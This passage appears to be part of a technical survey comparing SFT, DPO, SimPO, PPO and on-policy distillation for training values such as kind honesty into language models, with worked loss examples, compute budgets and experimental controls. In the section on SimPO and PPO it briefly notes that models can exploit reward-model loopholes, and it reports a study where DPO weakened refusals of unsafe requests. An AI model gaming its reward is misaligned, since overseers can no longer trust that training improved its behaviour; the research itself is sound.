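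The reference model's pull is also weaker in practice than the derivation suggests. If judges preferred the chosen answer 69% of the time, the loss would be lowest at a margin of 0.8, since $\sigma(0.8)$ is 0.69. But pairs labelled from a constitution usually have only one verdict each, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The model stops changing only because the weights on the pairs shrink or the developer ends the run. This helps explain why Geng and colleagues' model went from six headings per answer to 81, even though the chosen answers had only three.

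Some variants of DPO stop rewarding a larger margin once it reaches a certain size. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) compares DPO with several of them, including IPO, whose loss is the squared distance between the unscaled margin and a fixed target. IPO therefore penalises a margin above the target as much as one equally far below it.

### One loss, two different outcomes

Suppose the frank reply to the cat owner is 80 tokens long and has a log-probability of −100, while a false reply has −90. (Such numbers are normal. A log-probability of −100 over 80 tokens means a typical token probability of about 0.29.) With β at 0.1, consider two possible results of training:

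| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Margin | DPO loss | SFT loss on chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −100 | −90 | 0 | 0.693 | 100 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −98 | −96 | 0.8 | 0.371 | 98 |
| Both fall | −104 | −102 | 0.8 | 0.371 | 104 |

If the log-probability of the chosen answer, the frank one, rises by 2 and that of the rejected answer falls by 6, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 6) = 0.8. If they instead fall by 4 and 12, the margin is 0.1 × (−4 + 12), which is also 0.8. The DPO loss is the same in both cases, even though the frank answer becomes about 7 times more likely in the first and about 55 times less likely in the second. The SFT loss would fall from 100 to 98 in the first case and rise to 104 in the second.

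In both cases the false reply is still about 7 times more likely than the frank one, because DPO only rewards improvement relative to the reference model. Meng and colleagues found something similar in real runs, where the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs after DPO.

### Likelihood displacement

Preference optimisation can make both the chosen and the rejected answer less likely, which makes other answers more likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls even as the preference loss goes down. It calls the displacement benign if the answers that become more likely are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse or even opposite in meaning.

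"Unintentional Unalignment" shows that DPO can lower the probability of the preferred response even in a very simple setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in a single token whether it agreed. After SFT on the preferred tokens, each model was trained with DPO on just one prompt. In every reported setting, the preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 at its lowest point. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and much of it went to "Yes", the opposite answer. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to harmless variants such as "yes".

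DPO can raise the score of a token that means the opposite of the chosen one. A model scores each token by how well the token's vector lines up with the model's internal state, and DPO moves that state along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chosen token "No" is (1, 0), the rejected token "Never" is (1.2, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0), where the first number stands for negativity. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−0.2, −1). Adding this to the state changes the score of "Never" by −1.24, "No" by −0.2 and "Yes" by +0.2. "No" has gained on "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" has gained on both because the state has also become less negative.

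For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's hidden vectors, the internal representations it computes at each token. If $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected answers, then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l\rangle - \lVert S_w\rVert^2$$

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. A higher score means a more similar pair, and the theory predicts a larger fall for the chosen answer. They tested this by training on subsets of UltraFeedback with different scores. The order of the scores matched the severity of the displacement, while counting the edits needed to turn one answer into the other predicted almost nothing. The displacement isn't confined to the training answers either. *DPO-Shift* found it on test data too: *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports a dramatic fall in the likelihood of both chosen and rejected answers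 there.

Razin and colleagues' safety experiment shows that DPO can weaken the value it is meant to instil. They used DPO to train two models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of each model's own answers with refusals preferred. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After training, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

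A set of pairs about painful truths could fail in the same way. If the student is usually evasive, many pairs will contrast a polished evasion with a clumsy one. Training can then make both less likely, but the loss doesn't determine whether the student becomes franker or starts telling comforting lies. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a related analysis in which an answer that appears in no pair receives no preference signal.

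Matching the two answers' structure, as advised earlier, could make a pair similar enough to cause displacement. Razin and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring. After they adjusted for length, pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have lower scores than pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers. A clear difference in values should therefore help even when the style is the same, though they didn't test pairs matched in this way. The developer can compute the scores before training, and should record the chosen answers' log-probabilities during it. A fall in these is a reason to read what the model now writes, but it isn't always harmful, since DPO often makes models better at following instructions despite it.

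### Adding an SFT term

The obvious remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen answer to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mixed}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\frac{-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen answer and α sets the strength of the new term. With α at 1, the mixed loss is 0.371 + 98/80 = 1.596 when the frank reply becomes more probable, and 0.371 + 104/80 = 1.671 when both replies become less probable. The better outcome now has a slightly lower loss.

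The added SFT term matters more as training goes on. At the start, DPO pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up with a strength of 0.05 (β times the weight of 0.5), and the SFT term adds 0.0125 (1/80). The SFT term's push stays constant while DPO's shrinks as the margin grows, and the two are equal at a margin of about 1.9.

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested this loss on school mathematics with Llama-2-70B-chat, pairing the model's correct solutions with its incorrect ones. The model solved 55.6% of the test problems before training, 61.8% after DPO alone, and 73.1% after DPO with the SFT term. DPO alone made the correct solutions in those pairs less likely, while adding the SFT term made them more likely. Running SFT first and then plain DPO reached only 60.3%, so an earlier SFT stage did not provide the same benefit as the SFT term.

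Their results also show a weakness of SFT. Training only on correct solutions reached 65.2% accuracy, but it raised the probability of incorrect solutions almost as much as that of correct ones, presumably because they shared so much text. Similarly, SFT on a frank reply may raise the probability of an evasive reply with the same condolence and gentle tone.

In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusals further, so an SFT term does not fully replace better pairs.

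Maiya and colleagues describe the first stage of their character training as DPO, but it also included an SFT term with a coefficient of 0.1 and a separate KL penalty on each token. The resulting characters therefore can't be credited solely to DPO's contrast between preferred and rejected responses.

### SimPO and PPO

SimPO, the method that Meng and colleagues introduced, removes the reference model. It replaces DPO's margin with the difference in average log-probability per token, minus a target γ:

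$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

SimPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs where the rejected answer is still more likely per token than the chosen one, regardless of which answer the starting model preferred. Its β values are not comparable with DPO's. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ between 0.5 and 1.5.

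SimPO's formula has no reference model, so only the learning rate, the variety of the data and the length of training limit how far the model moves. The target margin, γ, also keeps pushing the two answers apart after the chosen one has taken the lead. With β at 2 and γ at 1, the weight on a pair is still one half when the chosen answer leads by 0.5 in log-probability per token, or 40 in total for two 80-token answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) argues from this gradient that SimPO can drive a model to extreme confidence whether or not the chosen answer is factually grounded, which would be a problem when training for honesty. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, the chosen answer can still become less likely.

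Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the usual reinforcement learning method in the older approach, which uses a reward model. It limits the size of each training step. DPO is derived from the same objective, so with perfect rewards and unlimited training the two methods would produce the same model.

In practice, PPO and DPO differ because PPO scores the model's current outputs. If the model becomes more likely to write a comforting lie that appears in none of the preference pairs, the lie will start to appear in those outputs, and the reward model can give it a low score. DPO can't correct the lie this way because it trains only on fixed pairs. But PPO is only as good as its reward model, and as Srivastava and Aggarwal note, models can learn to exploit loopholes in the reward instead of improving. Bhatia and colleagues found that PPO, DPO and SimPO can change a model's values differently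 even when they train on the same pairs.

### On-policy distillation

The DPO stage in character training is a form of context distillation, since the student is meant to learn to behave without the constitution as the teacher does with it. Preference pairs do this indirectly, and the student can learn the teacher's style from them along with the character. Some researchers have therefore proposed replacing DPO with on-policy distillation.

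In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, the student writes an answer and the teacher, without writing anything, computes how probable it finds each token. For character training, the teacher can be a frozen copy of the student with the constitution $c$ in its prompt. The penalty for token $t$ is

$$\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid c,x,y_{<t})$$

The average of this penalty over the student's own writing is the reverse KL divergence, which reaches zero when the student matches the teacher. Suppose the student follows its condolence to the cat owner with "Every cat is different". The student gave "Every" a probability of 0.40 and the teacher gives it only 0.02, so the penalty is the natural logarithm of their ratio, 20, or about 3. After "Every cat is", both models give "different" a high probability, so the penalty on that word is close to zero. The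 correction therefore falls mainly on "Every", where the reply turned evasive.

| Method | Source of the training text | Feedback | When the push ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Teacher or person | Every token | The student matches the demonstrations |
| DPO | Fixed pairs | One comparison per pair | Never fully, if labels are consistent |
| SimPO | Fixed pairs | One comparison per pair | Never fully, but it fades past the target |
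| PPO | Student | Usually one score per answer | Higher reward no longer outweighs the KL penalty |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Every token | The student matches the teacher |

On-policy distillation also lets the student practise recovering from its own mistakes, which SFT doesn't because its demonstrations contain only the teacher's words. Distillation can restore lost behaviour too. Thinking Machines trained a Qwen model on company documents mixed with chat data, and its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. Distilling from the original model brought the score back to 83% without any loss of the new knowledge.

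*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a constitution. The target value was a precise degree of caution about money, under which the model should take a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100 but prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5. Two Gemma models came close to matching their prompted teachers on the main test, while two Qwen models improved much less. The pattern reversed when the question format changed. The best distilled Qwen models chose correctly in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46% to 57% for the versions trained with SFT or DPO. On Gemma, the SFT and DPO versions did as well as the distilled ones or better.

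These results show that the proposal can work, but they don't isolate the training objective. The SFT and DPO versions trained on different prompts, in the format of the main test, and the distillation figures are the best from twelve constitutions. As a side effect, distillation made all four models more inclined to favour immediate rewards.

The teacher can also cause problems. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) found that a safety constitution in the prompt made the teacher's answers too short and cautious, and that the reverse KL loss amplified this in the student. To counter this, it fine-tuned the teacher first. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin et al.) found that the same loss reduces the variety of the student's answers and gives unstable signals where the teacher is uncertain. Both problems could well affect conversations about grief,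 where there are many good next sentences.

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* adds that the teacher must share the student's patterns of thinking and still offer something new. A prompted copy should easily meet the first condition, but anything new has to come from the prompt. If the constitution barely changes how the model answers the cat's owner, there is almost nothing to distil.

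### What the losses predict for values

The formulas suggest when each method should work better. What follows is prediction, not a report of results.

SFT should suffice when the model rarely shows the value and good demonstrations are available. It pushes hardest on tokens to which the model assigns low probability, so it can introduce answers the model would almost never write. It should also be the safer choice when the right amount of a quality matters. If the demonstrations are frank and gentle, SFT trains the model only to match their frankness, whereas DPO can keep increasing frankness for as long as training lasts.

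Training on preference pairs should help most when the model already writes both good and bad answers and the two are very similar. An honest reply and an evasive one may offer the same condolences, in the same tone, with most of the same advice. SFT on the honest reply raises the probability of much of this shared text, while DPO concentrates on the few words that distinguish the honest reply from the evasive one. This advantage depends on the two replies differing clearly in the value being taught. Without a clear difference, the risk of likelihood displacement rises.

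In theory, the mixed loss seems the best choice for a value such as telling hard truths kindly. The preference pairs would train the model to favour honesty over false comfort, and the SFT term would keep it close to replies that are also kind.

A developer could test the central prediction by building several sets of preference pairs that share the same chosen answers but have increasingly large gaps in values between the chosen and rejected answers. They would then train one model on each set with DPO and another on the chosen answers alone with SFT. DPO's advantage in the stance test should grow with the gap and disappear as the gap approaches zero. If the advantage is the same at every gap, it comes from something other than the contrast in values.

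## Matching data, tokens and computing between the two methods

Training one copy of a model with DPO on pairs and another with SFT on the chosen answers from those pairs gives the DPO copy twice as much text, because each pair also contains a rejected answer. A developer who wants to give both methods the same budget first has to decide what to count: prompts, examples (a demonstration counts as one, and so does a pair), trained tokens, tokens generated by teachers and judges, money spent on writing and labelling, computing, optimiser steps (updates to the weights, each from one batch of examples) or trial runs to find good settings. Making one of these equal usually makes another unequal.

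### A thousand prompts

Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts about painful truths, each with a good answer and a rejected answer of 500 tokens apiece. SFT on the good answers trains on 0.5 million tokens, and DPO on the pairs trains on 1 million. The table compares these two runs with four others, each of which changes either the SFT or the DPO run to make the trained tokens equal. All runs use batches of 16 examples, and each makes one pass through its data (an epoch) unless otherwise noted. The last column gives computing relative to the first row.

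| Training run | Prompts | Generated tokens | Trained tokens | Optimiser steps | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 1,000 demonstrations | 1,000 | 0.5M | 0.5M | 63 | 1.0 |
| DPO, 1,000 pairs | 1,000 | 1M | 1M | 63 | 2.7 |
| SFT, 2,000 prompts | 2,000 | 1M | 1M | 125 | 2.0 |
| SFT, two good answers per prompt | 1,000 | 1M | 1M | 125 | 2.0 |
| SFT, two epochs | 1,000 | 0.5M | 1M | 126 | 2.0 |
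| DPO, 500 pairs | 500 | 0.5M | 0.5M | 32 | 1.3 |

If the number of prompts is doubled for SFT, the SFT copy is trained on twice as many situations as the DPO copy. Its examples might include failing businesses and medical results while the DPO copy's are mostly about pets, and it might do better on unfamiliar tests for that reason alone.

Giving SFT two good answers per prompt keeps the situations the same, but half of the SFT data is then good answers that the DPO copy is not trained on. Training on two differently worded frank replies to the cat's owner may also help the SFT copy by making it less likely to learn the wording of either.

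A second epoch needs no new text, but a repeated demonstration probably teaches less than a new one, and it makes the student more likely to memorise the teacher's phrases.

Cutting DPO to 500 pairs matches the original SFT run in trained tokens but halves the number of situations and training steps. If the DPO-trained copy then does worse, that may only be because training stopped too early.

No SFT run in the table matches DPO on 1,000 pairs in every column. The run with two good answers per prompt comes closest. Doubling its batch size to 32 would also match the number of steps, but not the amount of computing, and the best learning rate (the size of each update) often changes with the batch size.

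Matching token counts also doesn't equalise the training signal, since SFT gets 1,000 targets from 1,000 tokens and DPO gets a single comparison. Generated tokens are hard to count too. If the rejected answers are the teacher's drafts from before the critique and rewrite, the developer has already generated them, and the SFT run leaves them unused.

### Estimating the computing

A model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ arithmetic operations per token for the forward pass, which computes the next token's probabilities. The backward pass, which computes how to change each weight, needs about $4N$, so training takes about $6N$ operations per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) and *sGPO* (2026) both use this estimate and count $2N$ per token for a reference model, which needs only the forward pass.

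At each position in a 500-token answer, SFT trains on one token, for $6N$. DPO has one token in the chosen answer and one in the rejected answer, and both go through the model in training and the reference model:

$$2 \times 6N + 2 \times 2N = 16N$$

A DPO run on 1,000 pairs takes about 2.7 times as much computing as an SFT run on 1,000 demonstrations (a ratio of 16 to 6). For a model with 8 billion parameters, the DPO run takes about 6.4 × 10¹⁶ operations and the SFT run about 2.4 × 10¹⁶. Most of the gap comes from the second answer in each pair. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) also notes that DPO uses twice as much data as SFT because it trains on pairs.

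The reference model never changes, so the training program can compute its scores once and store them. Over $E$ epochs the ratio is then

$$\frac{12NE + 4N}{6NE} = 2 + \frac{2}{3E}$$

Preference optimisation with a reference model uses 2.7 times as much compute as SFT for one epoch and about 2.2 times as much for three, and the ratio approaches 2 in a long run. SimPO, which has no reference model, uses exactly twice as much compute as SFT under the same assumptions.

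These figures leave out the prompt, which the model has to process even though the loss excludes it. A prompt containing a 2,000-token document therefore makes an example with a 500-token answer take five times as much computing, without adding any trained tokens. The ratio between the methods stays the same if the program processes the prompt once for each answer.

The ratio changes a little with LoRA, a common technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA avoids roughly half of the backward pass, reducing training compute to about $4N$ per token, but the reference model still uses $2N$. A pair then takes $12N$ per position and a demonstration takes $4N$, a ratio of 3.

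With full fine-tuning, DPO on 1,000 preference pairs uses as much computing as supervised fine-tuning on 2,667 demonstrations, but trains on as many tokens as 2,000 demonstrations. The two methods therefore can't be matched on both computing and trained tokens unless DPO's reference scores require no extra computing.

Generating the data can take more computing than training on it. A teacher ten times the size of an $N$-parameter student uses $20N$ operations to write each token, while the student uses $6N$ to train on it. If the two methods are matched on total computing, the number of drafts, critiques and judgments behind each example matters more than the choice of loss.

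### Paying for answers and labels

Training also costs little money. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA on 10,000 mathematics examples in about an hour, on hardware that rented for $1.75 an hour. That is about $0.0002 per example. (The paper gives $0.00001, which doesn't follow from its own figures.) They paid $0.0023 for each demonstration GPT-4o wrote and $0.0011 for each preference judgment it made. They cite estimates that a person would charge between $0.50 and $1 for either.

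At those prices, a pair costs half as much as a demonstration. But the researchers generated the answers in these pairs with a small model they ran themselves, so the price mostly reflects the judging. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), most of the money went on judging. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote conversations with two candidate endings, and a larger model compared the endings 32 times for each pair. For the helpfulness data, the writing cost about $16 and the judging $1,053. The judge generated 55 times as many tokens as the writer.

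A developer building pairs to teach a value can often avoid that expense. If the teacher was instructed to write a comforting falsehood, the label is known in advance and one check per pair should be enough. There is no general exchange rate between pairs and demonstrations because their costs depend on how they are made, so a comparison at equal cost should state how each was made and priced.

### Studies that fix the budget

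Raghavendra and colleagues did the most direct work on dividing a budget between the two methods. They set budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples and allocated 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of each to SFT and the rest to DPO. They did more than 1,000 training runs across four tasks and several sizes of Llama and Qwen models.

Below about 1,000 examples, using them all for SFT worked best. With more examples, a larger share of preference pairs tended to work best. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT. But running DPO directly on a pretrained model worked badly, especially in mathematics, because the model hadn't learned to write out its steps. Switching less than a tenth of the examples to SFT raised scores on mathematics and similar tests by 15% to 20%.

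These budgets count a pair as one example, which favours DPO. With 20,000 examples and a quarter of them used for SFT, the mixed model trains on 5,000 demonstrations and 15,000 pairs, or 35,000 answers in all, compared with 20,000 for the all-SFT model. If the answers are about equally long, the mixed model trains on 75% more tokens and, by the estimate above, uses 2.25 times the computing. These differences could explain some of its advantage at large budgets.

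The comparison between 5,000 and 20,000 examples still holds when measured in answers, though. The smaller budget, which is mostly pairs, contains 8,750 answers and the larger one contains 25,000, so the smaller budget did as well with about a third of the text.

The mathematics data has another mismatch, because GPT-4o wrote the demonstrations while a lightly trained Llama model wrote both answers in each pair. For the helpfulness data, which is better matched, Raghavendra and colleagues pooled two datasets in which people had rated several answers to each prompt. They split the prompts at random and used the best-rated answer for SFT and the best and worst for DPO.

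Banerjee and colleagues fixed the budget in dollars. They used a price of $1.30 for a human-labelled preference pair and measured a cost of about one cent for a synthetic helpfulness pair, so $100 bought either 76 human-labelled pairs or about 9,800 synthetic ones. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with SFT on the chosen answers, then DPO on the same pairs, and repeated each run once with a different random seed.

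Synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars of spending. Human data matched it on helpfulness only at $13,000, and then exceeded the synthetic peak for just two of the three models. On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data. Every model went through both SFT and DPO, so these results compare data sources and can't show which training method is better.

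Comparing methods at a single budget can be misleading. When the synthetic budget reached $1,000, one model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 0.876 to 0.794, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. If SFT and DPO peak at different amounts of data, a comparison at one amount can test one method while it is still improving and the other after it has started to get worse. Training each method on three or four amounts of data avoids this.

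In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) looked for the range of good splits instead of the single best one. They used the same five shares and four similar tasks, with budgets of up to 15,000 examples and models of up to 14 billion parameters. After SFT, they used either DPO or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's own answers to the same prompt.

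For most tasks, splits covering 55% to 75% of the possible range came within 10% of the best score. This range of good splits was generally wider for larger models and when demonstrations cost more than pairs. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest trying the five splits on a small model and using the middle of its good range for the large one. In their data, this met a 5% tolerance in 94.3% of cases.

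A 10% tolerance is generous, so the choice of split may matter more than this result suggests. If a model trained on the best split solves 80% of the problems, a split that produces a model solving 72% still counts as near-optimal. Wang and colleagues point out that larger models tend to have higher peak scores, so the same percentage allows a larger absolute shortfall. They left budgets under 5,000 examples out of the scaling analysis because the results were too noisy, and many datasets for teaching a value are smaller than that. Most of their results come from one seed, although a check with three seeds on two tasks showed similar trends.

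None of these studies measured whether a model had acquired a specified value. Raghavendra and colleagues measured mathematics, following checkable instructions, and how often a judge preferred the model's summaries and helpful answers to reference ones. Banerjee and colleagues measured only the summaries and helpful answers. Wang and colleagues measured similar skills, but scored helpfulness with a reward model and summaries by their overlap with a reference. The helpfulness judge in the first two studies checked for harmful language, but it was also instructed to rank answers as most people would, so it might well prefer a reassurance such as "there is nothing you could have done".

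All the tests also resembled the training data. That SFT works better below 1,000 examples is a reasonable first guess for values, since a model needs examples of the desired behaviour before it can refine it. But a model that has already been through general SFT can write both frank and evasive answers, so its threshold could be much lower.

### Tuning effort and faulty baselines

Poorly chosen settings can affect results as much as a poorly chosen method. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, re-examined several papers on mathematical reasoning which had reported that new ways of blending SFT with reinforcement learning beat the usual sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

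Two bugs had lowered the SFT baseline's score. The first, in the widely used training library DeepSpeed, discarded the gradients from all but the first part of each batch. The second averaged the loss within small groups of examples and then averaged the groups, which gave too much weight to tokens in groups with less text. Fixing both raised the SFT model's average score from 48.3 to 54.0. The first bug caused most of the shortfall, and it did not affect the blended methods because they ran in different software. With both bugs fixed, SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored 57.0 on the main mathematics tests, while the best blended method scored 53.2.

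One of the papers also trained its baseline with a learning rate ten times lower, larger batches and a different schedule. Those settings alone lowered SFT's score by 5.5 points. Readers would normally attribute a gap of that size between SFT and DPO to the methods themselves.

Giving both methods identical settings doesn't ensure a fair comparison. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared SFT, DPO and other methods in a single software framework, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for all of them. On school mathematics, SFT beat DPO by 54.4% to 49.1% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, DPO beat SFT by 83.9% to 76.4%, and SFT barely improved on the starting model's 75.8%.

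Li attributes the reversal to the model's size, but a learning rate too low for SFT on the larger model would also explain it. Raghavendra and colleagues used a rate 50 times higher than Li's for SFT on models of similar size, and Wang and colleagues used one 10 times higher. Both groups trained DPO at a tenth of their SFT rate. Li also trained the larger model with LoRA, which often needs a higher rate. Li found that LoRA made little difference at 3 billion parameters, but that check used the same learning rate.

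Each method should therefore have its own search for good settings, with the same number of trial runs. Twelve runs per method could combine four learning rates with three training lengths for SFT, and with three values of β for DPO. The developer should choose the best settings on a separate set of prompts, by a rule fixed in advance, and use the final tests only on the final runs. If the best learning rate is the highest or lowest one tried, the developer should extend the search in that direction.

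The final runs need several seeds, and the developer has to check that changing the seed changes the run. In Li's first experiments, a default setting in the data loader presented the examples in the same order whatever the seed, so most of the runs meant to differ by seed were identical. Comparing the loss curves of two seeds takes a minute and would have exposed this fault. After it was fixed, two DPO runs with different seeds on the 3-billion-parameter model scored 16.5% and 12.4%. Measuring a difference of a few points takes at least three seeds, and five would be better.

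### The runs that separate the explanations

Both methods should start from a model that already answers in the normal format of an assistant. Otherwise DPO suffers from the weakness that Raghavendra and colleagues found when they skipped SFT. However, general SFT data may contain the value under test. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had a model remove every example relevant to the values they were studying from such data, which left 19,748 examples for preparing base models for DPO on single values. Their SFT and DPO data differed in source and amount, so the study isn't a matched comparison, but a team can start every run from a similarly neutral model.

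Besides the DPO run itself, three others are worth making:

1. SFT on exactly the chosen answers from the pairs.
2. SFT on those answers plus a second good answer to each prompt, which matches DPO in trained tokens.
3. DPO on the same pairs with the labels swapped in a random half of them.

The SFT run on the chosen answers uses the same prompts and good writing as DPO, so neither can explain a difference between the two methods. The remaining difference is the effect of the rejected answers, including the extra text and computing they add.

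This run tests the training objective fairly, but it may understate how well SFT can work, because a chosen answer in a pair only needs to be better than the rejected one. The best of eight evasive replies to the cat's owner could be useful in a pair and still be a bad demonstration. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025), which trained models that handle images as well as text, raises the concern that a dataset built for DPO may favour DPO. It repeated the comparison on data filtered to suit SFT, for instance by keeping only chosen answers of under 30 words, and DPO's advantage shrank but didn't disappear. The equivalent check for a value is to have the teacher rewrite any chosen answer that would be a bad demonstration, and to use the improved answers in both runs.

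The token-matched SFT run tests whether DPO outperforms SFT only because it processes more text. For this test, adding a second good answer to each prompt is better than using 2,000 prompts, because it leaves the range of situations unchanged. If there is no money for more answers, a second epoch is acceptable. A developer who cares about computing should extend the run with a third more demonstrations to match DPO's total computing.

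The run with shuffled labels uses the same texts, tokens, steps, computing and settings as real DPO, and lacks only the information about which answer is better. On average, its pairs push the model equally towards frankness and away from it. If the model trained on shuffled labels also becomes franker, the cause must be something other than the labels, such as exposure to the subject or a general disturbance from DPO training. The developer should swap exactly half of the labels, because a coin toss for each pair would leave some imbalance in a small set.

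Shuffling the labels can't separate the effect of the value from the effect of style. If the chosen answers are usually longer as well as franker, swapping half of the labels removes both patterns. Only the checks on the pairs before training can address this problem.

Suppose that the stance test gives these (invented) shares of answers that admit the painful fact, averaged over five seeds:

| Run | Share admitting the fact |
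|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.30 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 0.50 |
| SFT with two good answers per prompt | 0.58 |
| DPO with shuffled labels | 0.33 |
| DPO | 0.62 |

DPO leads the simplest SFT run by 12 points, but matching the tokens reduces the lead to 4, which is the best estimate of DPO's advantage at equal tokens. If seeds differ by 3 or 4 points, it would take more runs to establish even that advantage. With only the second and last rows, the developer would have reported the full 12 points. The labels clearly matter, since shuffling them removes nearly all of DPO's improvement.

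These controls are affordable. Wang and colleagues estimate that the computing for DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model costs $0.0003 per example, or 30 cents for one epoch over 1,000 pairs. At that rate, 24 trial runs and five seeds for each of the four final runs would cost about $13. Even with several epochs, testing the 44 models would probably cost more than training them.

### Comparing at equal drift

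Two runs with the same number of tokens can change a model by very different amounts. If the DPO copy is franker only because it has moved further from the starting model, more SFT, or SFT at a higher learning rate, might have produced the same result. The KL divergence from the starting model measures this drift across everything the model writes, not only its stance on a topic. To estimate it, the developer has the trained model answer a set of prompts, adds up the differences between the two models' log-probabilities for those answers, and divides by the total number of tokens. Without the division, a model could appear to have drifted further just because it writes more.

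Each run should save several checkpoints, so that the developer can set the value score against the drift. Here is an invented example with three checkpoints:

| Share of training done | SFT drift | SFT score | DPO drift | DPO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| Two thirds | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| All | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.64 |

At equal tokens, DPO scores higher than SFT at every checkpoint. At an equal drift of 0.04, SFT scores 0.51 and DPO 0.46. DPO changes the model faster, but SFT gains more frankness per unit of change. On these figures, a developer with little data and few worries about side effects would choose DPO, while one who needs to preserve a carefully tuned assistant might prefer SFT.

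Studies should report drift on prompts about painful truths, where some drift is the purpose of the training, separately from drift on requests for recipes or code, where it is mostly unwanted. KL divergence also doesn't distinguish between kinds of change, so a model that switches from bullet points to prose may drift a long way without any change in its values.

Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, offer an alternative that stays closer to values. They saved six checkpoints each from an SFT run and a DPO run, and they divide the average shift in every other value by the size of the gain on the target value:

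$$\tilde{\delta}_v(w) = \frac{\text{average shift in value } w}{\left|\text{gain on target value } v\right|}$$

Suppose SFT raises frankness by 0.25 and lowers kindness by 0.05, while DPO raises frankness by 0.34 and lowers kindness by 0.10. The ratios of the change in kindness to the change in frankness are −0.20 and −0.29, so DPO lowers kindness more for each unit of frankness gained. The ratio is useless when the gain is close to zero, because with a gain of 0.01, a random shift of 0.02 in kindness would look like a side effect twice as large as the intended one.

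## What the comparisons have found

A direct test would train one copy of a model on the chosen answers and another on the full preference pairs, using the same number of trained tokens, and then measure a value specified beforehand. No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to do all of this. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) is the closest in design. It covers SFT, DPO and the reinforcement learning method GRPO, and tests value preferences on cases that the training data did and didn't cover. Most other evidence comes from studies that measured a model's values after each stage of ordinary post-training, or that used both methods to train the same trait but with different data.

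The best-known conclusion from this work is that SFT sets a model's values and preference optimisation rarely changes them. Bhatia and colleagues reached it in the study that introduced the stance test, but their tables give reasons to doubt the claim about preference optimisation.

### Stances after SFT

Bhatia and colleagues started with four pretrained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3. They fine-tuned two copies of each model for three epochs, one on about 256,000 training examples from real GPT-3.5 conversations in WildChat and the other on Alpaca, a set of about 47,000 synthetic instructions and answers.

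Training on WildChat made the models much more neutral. For Llama-3-3B, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38 on immigration and by 0.73 on abortion. The drift time was 0.09 in both cases, which corresponds to the first checkpoint after training began. By then the model had trained on about 64,000 conversations, so the shift could have happened much earlier.

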